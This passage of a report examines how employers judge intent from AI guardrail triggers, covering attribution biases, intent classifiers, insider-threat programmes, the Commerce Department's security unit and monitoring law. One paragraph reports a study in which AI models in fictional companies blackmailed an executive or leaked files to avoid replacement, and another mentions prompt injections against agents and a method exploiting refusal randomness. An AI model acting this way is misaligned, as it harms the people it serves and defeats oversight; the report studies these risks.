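| Do colleagues on the same task trigger the filter? | Six of eight do | None of eight do |
| Does she trigger only this filter? | Yes | No, she has also tried to open claims and underwriting files |
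| Does it persist? | Yes, every time renewals are due | Yes, whether or not renewals are due |

In the first version, the task itself is probably the cause. Account managers have to prepare renewal letters, and the company may not have given them an approved way to do it with the assistant. An analyst should report the problem to whoever runs the renewals process and close the case against her. She still broke the rules by trying repeatedly if she understood the notice, but most of her colleagues have the same problem.

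In the second version, the cause is probably specific to her, but that still doesn't show bad intent. She may have missed the training or be working on a project that none of the eight colleagues knows about. If her manager knows of no such project, and she sent the lists to a private address after accepting a job with a competitor, deliberate misuse becomes the likely explanation.

Kelley's questions can also mislead. A thief who wants only the customer list may trigger only the filter that protects it, so a record of triggers on one filter can reflect either a work task or a target. The thief may also steal the list only once, and Kelley's model would tend to point to circumstances as the cause. If refusals are partly random, a colleague may have made the same request without being blocked. The same AI model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, and Kireyev built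 a method on that randomness. An analyst should therefore look at what colleagues asked for as well as their triggers.

People often neglect to compare an employee's behavior with that of colleagues. When Leslie McArthur tested Kelley's model in 1972, information about how other people behaved influenced participants' explanations much less than information about how the same person behaved in other situations or at other times. An analyst who opens one employee's file may not even have the records of that employee's colleagues on the screen.

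### How reviewers misjudge intent

People tend to attribute behaviour to character even when they know the person was under pressure. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour).

| What readers believed about the writer | Attitude inferred from a favourable essay | Attitude inferred from a critical essay |
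|---|---|---|
| Chose which side to argue | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Had to argue the assigned side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Knowing that the writer had no choice should have removed most of the gap, but it only cut it from about 42 points to 21. An analyst may make the same mistake with the developer whose manager told her to investigate a flaw. He may accept that she was following instructions and still think she is a bit too interested in hacking.

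Reviewers also judge conduct by its outcome. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

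The study's participants were experts reading records in their own field, which makes it a close comparison for security analysts. If two employees upload the same spreadsheet with the same lack of attention and only one file leaks, the employee whose file leaked is a more urgent case, but she was no more careless than the other. An outcome is evidence of her intent only if her wanting it made it more likely, as when a customer list reaches the competitor who has just hired her.

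A harmful side effect can also look intended. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Most people (82%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect.

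Philosophers disagree about whether the effect is a mistake, since "intentionally" may be a reasonable word for harm that someone knowingly accepts. An employer who uses the word risks blurring the Model Penal Code's distinction between acting knowingly and acting purposely. An employee who bypasses a filter to meet a deadline may know that customers' data will leave the company but not want it to.

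The guardrail's response may also influence reviewers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged how chatbots should respond to various requests. The chatbot's actual response accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, and the user's intent for about 0.04%. Those people were not investigating anyone for misconduct, but an analyst who sees a stern refusal below a prompt may assume that the prompt deserved it. The analyst could guard against this by reading the prompt and the work ticket, then writing down what the employee was probably trying to do before looking at the refusal and the outcome.

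### AI models as judges of intent

An employer could instead ask an AI model to read the sequence of requests. But researchers need cases where they already know what the person intended to test whether a model can judge intent, and recent studies mostly lack such cases.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained models to state what a user was trying to do before deciding whether the request was harmful. The training data consisted of 1,275 difficult prompts, and annotators guessed each writer's intent from the prompt alone. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their labels matched the original dataset's for 72% of prompts.

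The best model reached an average F1 score of 0.836 on five other tests. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that were harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model caught, and 1 is perfect. The approach improved the classifiers, but the score measures agreement with labels that nobody had checked against the writers' actual purposes. The model did worst, at 0.743, on the test built from real users' conversations. The errors that none of the main training methods fixed included those on dual-use requests and on harmless prompts with alarming words, which are the cases an employer would most need help with.

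Other detectors assess content and don't try to measure intent. The cyber-misuse detector that Alfano and colleagues tested looks for harmful content in requests and in the model's own assistance. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores the severity of content from 0 to 100. Users choose how strict to be, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. A prompt that scores 45 is therefore unsafe at a threshold of 40 and acceptable at 60, though the person's intent is the same. An employer that used these results in an employee's risk score would be treating its own choice of threshold as a fact about the employee.

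Researchers can also decide the intent themselves when they create test cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, each broken into smaller requests. This removes the guesswork, but no real person had any of these aims. In another part of the benchmark, the harmful cases are successful prompt injections against an AI agent. The user had asked for something harmless, so it would be a mistake to infer from a correct flag that the user intended harm.

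None of these studies tested a model on employees whose intentions an investigation had established. Until a study does, an employer can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a model's classification of a person as intending harm. The classification may still help an analyst decide which conversation to read first.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft describe tools that look for eight kinds of AI behaviour that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to become attached. The tools examine only the AI's responses. About 14% of the best version's flags were wrong (a precision of 0.86), and it caught 76% of the behaviour it was looking for. The researchers caution that the detections "should not be used to make judgments about specific users or conversations".

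The warning concerns psychological harm, so it applies to employees' intent only by analogy. Akpinar and colleagues argue that harm depends on facts about the user that the system can't see, and the same is true of intent, so the analogy is a good one. Employers also risk confusing an AI's conduct with a user's, since Microsoft's insider-risk software can give an employee points for sensitive information in an assistant's answer.

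### Patterns across many interactions

In presenting its new monitoring system, OpenAI argues that harmful intent often becomes clear only when someone views several interactions together. Bad actors may coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. This is a good reason not to judge each request on its own, since an employer who looked only at the worst single prompt would be unlikely to catch a careful misuser.

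*Magnet* (2026) describes a detector for this problem that tracks the capabilities a user has gained across sessions instead of relying on her stated purpose. This could catch someone whose stated reasons are all false. But a security engineer gains many of the same capabilities as an attacker, so tracking what a user may now be able to do doesn't reveal what she plans to do.

Looking across interactions is compatible with the warning against judging individuals from automated detections. A pattern can justify having a person read the record, even if it can't justify a conclusion about the employee. The wider record can also clear the employee, since a question about exploiting a flaw looks less suspicious beside two weeks of messages about repairing it. OpenAI argues that broader context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse.

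Before an employer decides what an employee meant, it should ask her. She may be able to name the project, manager or confusing notice that explains the sequence of requests, and the analyst can then check her explanation.

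## What insider-threat programmes have learned

Organisations were judging staff by their computer records long before AI guardrails existed. Many do this through an insider-threat programme, set up to prevent, detect and handle harm caused by their own staff, by accident or on purpose. Most of the evidence from these programmes concerns stolen files, sabotage and leaked secrets, and only the most recent reports mention AI use.

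### How a programme works

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). According to the White House, the order required every agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force to set standards. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* followed in 2012 and covers threats including espionage and violence. Since 2016 the Defense Department has also required contractors with access to classified information to run insider-threat programmes, and many other companies run them voluntarily.

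The policy has four main requirements, according to the Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021). An agency must monitor what people do on classified networks, evaluate personnel security information, train employees to recognise and report threats, and bring the information together for central analysis and response. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) argues that mature programmes can act before a threat reaches a critical point.

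In a company's programme, a small central team, often called a hub, might receive sign-in logs, file downloads, door-badge records, notices from human resources and tips from colleagues. An analyst triages the alerts and closes those with an obvious explanation. For each of the rest, the analyst opens an inquiry, looks at the person's recent work, consults a lawyer and perhaps speaks to the person's manager. The hub then closes the case or refers it to the police, a supervisor or an employee assistance programme, which helps staff with problems such as debt or addiction.

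The main reason to have a hub is that separate records can mislead. At the insurance company, the data-loss filter's log shows that an account manager tried to upload a customer list. Human resources has her resignation letter, and the sales team has a schedule showing that her renewal letters are due on Friday. Anyone who saw only the first two records would suspect theft, but the schedule suggests she was finishing her work before she left. If a hub collects violations and signs of personal trouble but not work schedules, its analysts will see many innocent cases in which they have the evidence that raises suspicion but not the evidence that explains it.

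### What confirmed cases show

Much of the advice for these programmes comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected records of more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001.

Early insider-threat studies involving the US Secret Service found that different crimes have different warning signs. Keeney and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. In about nine out of ten, a specific event, such as a dismissal or a dispute with the employer, set off the attack. About eight in ten of the attackers had already behaved in ways that worried people at work. Randazzo and colleagues (2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, where most of the insiders wanted money and few had struck their managers as difficult. A programme that watches for angry employees may therefore miss embezzlers even if it catches saboteurs.

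Timing was more revealing in thefts of intellectual property, such as source code and product designs. CERT found that most employees who stole such material took at least some of it within a month of leaving. Many employers now check what departing staff have downloaded.

CERT also studies unintentional insiders, whom it defines as people who cause harm, or make serious harm much more likely, without malicious intent. They send data to the wrong address, fall for phishing emails, lose laptops or throw records away carelessly. The category is broader than careless misuse because it also covers deliberate acts done without malice. It would include the employee who renames columns to get her report past a filter, whom an employer might class as a deliberate misuser. Any comparison between CERT's figures and an employer's own has to allow for this difference.

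A larger problem is that confirmed cases show what guilty people did, but not how many innocent people did the same. Suppose 1,000 people leave a company in a year and five of them steal from it. Suppose also that half of the thieves copy an unusual number of files in their last month, as do 10% of the honest leavers, who are handing over projects or saving family photos. An alarm for unusual copying would flag two or three thieves and about 100 honest people. CERT's cases can help estimate how often thieves copy unusual numbers of files, but not how often honest leavers do, because the cases include no honest leavers.

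The cases are also unrepresentative of insiders in general, because they leave out thieves who were never caught. And investigators already know how a case ended when they look for warning signs, so they may give weight to an argument with a manager that everyone would otherwise have forgotten.

### The share of incidents that are malicious

Two annual reports supply most of the figures that vendors and security staff quote. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) draws on interviews with 8,750 security and IT practitioners. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines incident records from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms.

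| | Ponemon Institute | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor or publisher | DTEX, which sells insider-risk software | Verizon, which sells security services |
| What it counts | 7,490 insider incidents at 354 organisations | More than 22,000 confirmed data breaches of all kinds |
| Carelessness | 53% (negligence) | 8% (errors) |
| Deliberate misuse | 27% (malicious or criminal insiders) | 3% (privilege misuse) |
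| Stolen credentials | 20% | Counts the thief as an outsider |

The percentages look very different because Verizon includes attacks by outsiders, who appear in most breaches. Verizon's full report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), attributes 12% of breaches to internal actors, down from 18% a year earlier, and notes that many of these were mistakes or unapproved workarounds. Both reports show between two and three careless incidents for every deliberate one. The agreement is only rough because Verizon's "misuse" can include knowing breaches of policy without malice.

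Neither source is a random sample. All 354 organisations in the Ponemon study had suffered at least one insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are. The Ponemon Institute (2022) warned in an earlier edition that its sampling was "not scientific" and that margins of error could not be applied. It scaled four weeks of data from each company up to a year and believed its sample leaned towards companies with mature security programmes. Verizon's figures depend on which cases its contributors handle. Errors fell from 25% of breaches in its 2024 report to 8% in 2026, but growth in other kinds of breach could shrink that share even if employees made as many mistakes as before.

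Readers also misunderstand what the percentages measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* presents Ponemon's 53% and 27% as shares of cost, but Ponemon gives them as shares of incidents. The $4.7 million Ponemon attributes to malicious insiders is about 24% of the $19.5 million total cost.

A worse mistake would be to treat 27% as the probability that a flagged employee is malicious. Ponemon counted only events that had already harmed an organisation's data or systems, which excludes nearly everything a guardrail stops and every false positive. In the earlier example of 10,000 employees, a flag raised the probability of deliberate misuse from 0.1% to 8%. An analyst who started from 27% instead of 0.1% would conclude from the same flag that the probability was 97%.

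DTEX also uses the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) to sell its approach. Its page for the report advertises that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. Companies with such programmes may differ from others in other ways, such as size and the quality of their other security, so comparing them can't show that the programmes caused the savings.

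### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

Behavioural detection software compares a person's actions with their own past behaviour and with their colleagues' behaviour. It might score sign-ins at odd hours, USB drive use, the number of files copied, or visits to job-search sites. Microsoft's insider-risk product is software of this type and can include AI use in its score.

Researchers need data to test this software, but companies rarely release their employees' logs and seldom know which employees are stealing. CERT therefore created synthetic companies, simulated their employees' sign-ins, emails, web visits, files and devices, and then added scripted insiders (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013).

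One widely used version contains 1,000 simulated employees, 70 of whom are malicious. Some start working after hours, copy data to a removable drive, upload it to WikiLeaks and leave the company. Others browse job sites, contact a competitor and use a thumb drive far more than before. The rest are disgruntled system administrators who install software that records their supervisor's keystrokes, then use the supervisor's account to send an alarming mass email.

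Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020) detected up to 85% of malicious insiders in this data, with a false positive rate of 0.78%. If those rates apply per person, about 89% of the employees flagged in the 1,000-person version would be malicious insiders. In a company with 10 misusers among 10,000 employees, the share would be about 10%, because misusers are 70 times rarer there.

A later version is more realistic, with five malicious insiders among 4,000 employees. Tuor and colleagues (2017) used it to test a detector that learned what was normal without seeing labelled attacks. On average, the detector scored the insiders' activity as more unusual than about 95.5% of all activity. An analyst who checked everyone scoring at least that high would have far less to read, but would still have nearly 180 people to look at on a typical day.

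The synthetic employees are also easier to judge than real ones. The scripted thieves follow patterns drawn from known cases, so a high score partly shows that a detector can recover a planted pattern. The innocent employees take over a sick colleague's accounts, work nights before a product launch or download a year's files because of a lawsuit only if a programmer thought to include such behaviour. The simulated logs cover 2010 and 2011, so they contain no conversations with AI assistants.

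Senator and colleagues (2013) instead analysed about 5.5 million actions a day from some 5,500 real employees at a large company. A separate team had inserted invented attacks into the data. The 50 user-days that the system ranked as most suspicious contained attacks at up to 65 times the rate of a random selection. If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious and that improvement held, about three of the 50 would be malicious and the other 47 would involve no wrongdoing. This is good evidence that software can produce a useful shortlist for an analyst to review, although the attacks were invented.

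Published audits that follow real alerts through to confirmed cases appear to be rare. Verizon's data-loss records include 858,440 alerts involving generative AI tools, but the summary doesn't include how many led to a finding against anyone. One of the few detailed accounts of a caseload exists because the programme had gone badly wrong.

### The Commerce Department's security unit

The US Department of Commerce employs about 47,000 people, including weather forecasters, census staff and patent examiners. In 2006 its Office of Security set up a small investigative unit that became the Investigations and Threat Management Service. In 2014 the department made this unit the hub of its insider-threat programme. The same agents could then flag an employee as suspicious, investigate her and pursue the case as a crime.

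No statute gave the unit criminal investigative powers, so it relied on a deputation from the US Marshals Service to protect the secretary of commerce and the Commerce Department's "critical assets". The unit read that phrase as covering offences from espionage to money laundering. The Marshals Service told the department's inspector general that the deputation covered only carrying weapons and making arrests while protecting the secretary or the department's facilities or equipment.

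Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, came under investigation in 2012, two years before the unit became the insider-threat hub. She had used a password shared across her office to get into a database relevant to her work. A 2021 report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff describes an allegation that she had downloaded unclassified information and passed it to a foreign national. Agents reportedly questioned her for seven hours and told her never to discuss it with anyone, including her superiors. Chen said they also gave her the words for an incriminating statement.

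The unit referred her to the FBI, which arrested her in front of her colleagues in 2014. She faced up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped every charge in 2015, but the department fired her. An administrative judge later found that the information she had shared was public and that the dismissal was unlawful. The department appealed and put her on indefinite leave.

In November 2022, ten years after the investigation began, she reached a settlement worth $1.8 million, according to the Committee of 100 (2022), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The ACLU's *In Historic Settlement, U.S. Government to Pay Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist*, a statement from her lawyers' side, divides this into $550,000 from the department and an annuity valued at $1.25 million.

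Her case began with a real event that had an ordinary explanation. A colleague or manager could have told the agents that the office shared the password and that her work involved the database. The agents could still have continued the inquiry, since a spy could also use a shared password, but the explanation would have made the event very weak evidence.

The unit also found at least one real violation. Chunzai Wang, an oceanographer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, was convicted of accepting a salary from the Chinese government. But prosecutors dropped five other counts and recommended no further prison time, and Wang served one night. Commerce's reviewers could find only two of the unit's investigations that had led to criminal charges, presumably those into Chen and Wang.

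### Searches, open cases and reprisals

The unit also searched whole agencies for suspects. To find links to Chinese programmes that recruit foreign-based scientists, it asked IT staff to search bureau servers for Mandarin phrases. Some were the names of recruitment programmes, while others were as general as "funding support" or the single word "thousand", which the agents had taken from the name of the Thousand Talents programme. A whistleblower told the Senate staff that the unit opened a case on a researcher if a Chinese university emailed them an invitation to apply. An employee could come under suspicion for a message she had only received, much as an AI user can set off a classifier through a newsletter in her inbox.

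The two reports disagree about why the unit did this. The Senate staff, after more than 100 interviews, concluded that it had targeted divisions with high proportions of Asian-American employees. Whistleblowers also claimed that agents had run ethnic surnames through secure databases. The Department of Commerce confirmed the Mandarin searches but found no evidence of searches for surnames and no first-hand or documentary evidence that bias had motivated specific cases. However, the unit's records were incomplete and some of the agents involved declined to be interviewed, which weakens that finding. The Senate staff relied heavily on people who had fallen out with the unit. Whatever the motive, a search for ordinary Mandarin words will mostly find people who read and write Mandarin.

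When the department's review began in 2021, the unit had about 1,945 open cases and 11 investigators. Only 54 cases, or about 3%, had reached the stage the unit called an investigation. As many as 85% to 90% had been inactive since before January 2020. These figures don't give a false positive rate for insider alerts, because many of the cases began with letters to the secretary. Agents had opened files on the writers and looked them up in databases even when a letter contained no apparent threat.

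An open case could hurt an employee even without a finding against her. According to the Senate staff, the unit left cases open in ways that damaged employees' chances of promotion or another government job. One employee had reported a stolen identity card. A senior official said he wouldn't necessarily call that employee's case closed, but he expected no further activity on it. Another employee reported online harassment by conspiracy theorists and came under investigation. The department eventually found the unit's allegations baseless, but they had delayed the transfer of the employee's security clearance for two years.

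Nobody outside the unit was in a good position to stop this. The unit made supervisors and even the department's lawyers sign non-disclosure agreements, so managers felt unable to discuss it with each other. John Costello, an official who tried to give the unit written rules in 2020, was himself investigated after he left.

In September 2021 the department decided to abolish the unit. SC Media's *Commerce deep sixes investigative unit* reported that some of its functions would move to the IT security division. The reviewers recommended a new hub that would analyse information but leave criminal investigations to others. They also wanted every old file to carry a warning that nobody should use it to act against an employee without a legal review and independent verification.

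### Positive deterrence

Some of CERT's own researchers have argued that programmes rely too much on watching and punishing people. Moore and colleagues (2016) called for positive incentives as well, an approach CERT later named positive deterrence. The idea is that employees are less likely to harm an organisation if they are absorbed in their jobs, feel connected to their colleagues and believe that the organisation values them and treats them fairly (which psychologists call perceived organisational support).

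To test this, Moore's team surveyed about two dozen organisations in an information-sharing group for people who run insider-threat programmes. The team asked how each organisation treated its staff and how often insiders had deliberately misbehaved. Organisations with more supportive practices reported less misbehaviour, which was more clearly linked to support than to engagement or connectedness.

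Two dozen is a very small sample, and security staff answering for a whole organisation may not know how supported their colleagues feel. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a company that has just suffered a theft may impose stricter controls on all its staff, who then feel less supported.

An older field experiment gives better evidence of cause, although it involved ordinary theft in factories. Greenberg (1990) studied three plants owned by one company, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15% after losing contracts. At one of these, an executive spent about an hour and a half explaining the cut, answering questions and expressing regret, while staff at the other got a brief announcement. Theft rose from about 3% to about 9% at the plant with the brief announcement, and to about 6% at the plant with the full explanation. It barely changed at the third plant, where pay stayed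 the same. The fuller explanation seems to have prevented roughly half of the extra theft.

It didn't prevent the other half, and critics of positive deterrence can point to insiders whom better management would not have won over, because they intended to deceive their employer before they were hired. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had agreed to spy for Cuba before she joined. She spied for 16 years while receiving awards for her work. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for their government or steal data.

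Moore and colleagues presented support as a complement to monitoring, so they can accept this objection. Limits on access can stop a planted spy who would ignore kindness, and fair treatment may keep an angry administrator from becoming a saboteur. Support also does not harm innocent people, whereas a more sensitive alarm flags more of them.

### AI users and AI agents as insiders

Security staff have begun to treat AI as part of the insider problem. In Verizon's 2025 data-loss records, the use of unauthorised AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action, with a share four times that of the year before. People submitted source code more often than any other material. Much of the increase could simply reflect wider use of AI, since the proportion of employees who regularly use it on company devices rose from 15% to 45% over the same period.

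Verizon also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their work devices. The guardrails on an employer's own assistant can't record that use. A hub that ranks staff by triggers may therefore look first at an employee who follows the rules and brings every awkward question to the approved assistant, and miss a colleague who pastes customer data into a personal chatbot.

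AI agents can also act as insiders themselves. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could send emails and read confidential files. Some blackmailed an executive or leaked documents when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their assigned goal. The researchers described this as a form of insider threat. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, listed hijacked goals, abuse of identity and privilege, and rogue agents among the ten main risks of agentic applications. Microsoft applies the same reasoning in its separate policy for risky agents, which gives an agent its own alerts.

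The practical step for employers is to give each agent its own identity in the logs and record who instructed it to do what. Otherwise an insider-threat hub will combine an agent's blocked actions with its user's resignation letter or poor performance review, and the user will look like a saboteur because of something the agent did on its own.

A hub can read guardrail triggers alongside work tickets and schedules, but the Commerce case suggests some limits. The person who triages triggers should not also build the disciplinary case, because an investigator who has spent weeks on a suspicion has a reason to want it confirmed. Each flag needs a date by which someone either closes it or writes down why it remains open. If the hub searches everyone's prompts for a list of words, it should record who chose the words and why, and check beforehand which groups of staff use them in ordinary work.

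Commerce's reviewers also wanted investigative units to track how many allegations they substantiated. An employer that did this for guardrail flags would learn what share of flagged employees had deliberately broken a rule, but not how often innocent people behave in the same way, which CERT's cases don't show either. To find out, it could have someone review the records of a small random sample of unflagged employees under the same rules, with the names removed. This would mean reading the conversations of people nobody suspects. Reviewing only work that staff had volunteered might be enough, although volunteers would probably be more careful than their colleagues.

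## The law on monitoring, scoring and disciplining employees

An employer that reads the conversations of employees it does not suspect, even to learn how often innocent people trigger a guardrail, may be breaking the law in Germany but is probably within its rights in Texas. European law requires employers to justify each step, from collecting prompts to dismissing someone over them. US law mostly lets private employers read what staff type on company systems and dismiss them for it, but it bans a few practices. Some of these rules are about to change, so an employee in Britain or California who is flagged in February 2027 may have rights she would have lacked in December 2026.

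### Collecting prompts and triggers

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week and then asked whether he had used the account privately. He replied in writing that he had not. The employer then produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of company computers.

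In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to private life and correspondence. He knew his employer banned personal use of work computers, but the employer did not appear to have warned him that it might read the content of his messages. The ruling gives national courts a set of questions to ask about monitoring rather than forbidding it. The right-hand column below applies those questions to the insurance company's AI assistant.

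| Question for the court | At the insurance company |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | "We may monitor IT use" might not tell staff that an analyst can read their prompts |
| How far did the monitoring go? | Counting triggers intrudes less than reading conversations |
| Did the employer have a legitimate reason? | Reading content needs a stronger reason than counting |
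| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | The analyst could look for a work ticket before opening the chat |
| What happened to the employee as a result? | A reminder is easier to justify than a dismissal |
| Were there safeguards? | Staff should know beforehand if anyone can open the content |

The ban on personal use did not settle the case, because an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". So an employee who asks the company's assistant about a lump in her neck probably keeps some protection, even if the rules allow only work questions. The extent of that protection is uncertain because the case concerned messages to other people. The ruling binds states, not companies, so she would depend on her national courts to apply it.

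Employers in the EU must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They need a legal basis for collecting personal data, usually a legitimate interest that makes the collection necessary. Employees' consent is seldom valid, because people who depend on an employer for their wages can't easily refuse. The employer has to tell staff what it collects and why, and carry out a written impact assessment before any monitoring likely to pose a high risk to their rights. It also can't freely reuse the data. An insurer that collects prompts to catch data leaks, for example, would need a separate justification for using them to judge who is working hard.

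In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring that broke several of these rules. The company hadn't done an impact assessment. Its software took regular screenshots and treated employees as idle if they didn't use the keyboard or mouse for between 3 and 15 minutes. CNIL pointed out that an employee might be on the phone or in a meeting during that time. An employer that treats every guardrail trigger as misconduct makes a similar error, because it takes what the software detected as proof of what the employee intended.

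Where German employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends to do with it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council could therefore bargain over who sees a trigger, how long the employer keeps it and whether it can lead to discipline.

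A labour court in Hamburg applied the rule to ChatGPT in January 2024. An employer had let staff use the chatbot through their private accounts, and the works council tried to stop this. The court sided with the employer because it could not see what they did in those accounts. The same reasoning suggests that a council would have a say over a company assistant whose logs the employer can search.

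UK law keeps most of the GDPR. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring, says employers must carry out an impact assessment when monitoring is intrusive or high-risk, for example because it involves profiling or is continuous. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. The consultation paper cites a 2025 survey in which a third of organisations said they actively monitored employees' digital activity, but notes that estimates of workplace monitoring range from 20% to 85%.

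American employers face fewer obstacles. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications, but its exceptions apply to most workplace systems. Consent from one party is enough, and employers usually obtain it through a policy or a notice at log-in. Another exception covers some equipment used in the ordinary course of business. A separate part of the Act governs stored prompts and lets the service provider authorise access to them. An insurer that runs its own assistant would probably qualify as the provider.

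Public employers must also respect the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, although this may not protect employees much. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's search of an officer's pager messages because it had a work-related purpose and was not excessive.

A few states, including New York, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. New York employers who monitor email, phone or internet use must tell new staff in writing and get an acknowledgement. The penalty is up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. New York exempts processes that manage the type or volume of internet use, don't target a particular individual and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A data filter that applies to everybody might qualify, but an analyst who pulls up one developer's prompts is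 looking at a particular individual.

An employee can sometimes see the record. The GDPR and its UK version give her the right to request a copy of her personal data, as does California's privacy law if the employer is large enough to be covered. The developer with three blocks could use this right to find out what the guardrails recorded. Most other US states give employees no general right to their monitoring data.

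### Scoring people

A risk score attracts more rules than the log behind it.

| Rule | When it applies | What the employer must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, and usually let the person contest the result before a human | 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision, without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person, hear her side and offer human review | February 2026 |
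| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | An AI system monitors and evaluates workers | Tell workers beforehand, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | Software replaces human judgment in decisions such as suspension or dismissal | Give notice, explain the result on request, and offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |

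Most of these rules depend on how much a human contributed to the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The UK government similarly warns that a process that starts with risk scores can become solely automated if human oversight is "token or not exercised in good faith". Approving every alert within seconds would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

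The score itself may also count as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score did when the lender relied heavily on it. If a manager always dismisses people whom the software rates as malicious, an employee could argue that the rating was the decision, even though the manager signed the dismissal letter.

The claims handler who could not share files for a week has a less certain case. The software restricted her before anyone had looked at the alert, so the decision was fully automated. But she would have to show that the restriction affected her about as seriously as a legal decision would. That would be easier if she had lost pay.

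She could also ask how the score worked. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice held that people subject to such automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone isn't enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An employer that buys a risk score from a vendor therefore needs to understand it well enough to explain that the handler's score came from text the assistant wrote.

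The high-risk rules in the EU AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. They cover AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and those used in decisions on promotion or dismissal. Software that only compares a count of triggers with thresholds set by an administrator may not count as an AI system under the Act. A model that reads an employee's prompts and rates her as dangerous is much more likely to count as one. The high-risk rules exempt some systems that do narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people.

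A guardrail that only blocks forbidden requests is not intended to evaluate workers. That could change if an employer used a general-purpose model to judge staff. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the maker's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and testing.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The wording is not limited to the police, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest the ban applies to private companies mainly when they act on behalf of law enforcement or have a legal duty to assess the risk of specific crimes, as banks do for money laundering. A company that profiles people to protect its own business, and only incidentally predicts crime, would usually fall outside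 the ban.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, so an insurer that used AI to predict which employees would steal, based only on their jobs, debts and performance reviews, would be taking a legal risk. The risk would be lower if it used AI to help an investigator examine a confirmed upload of the customer database, because the ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

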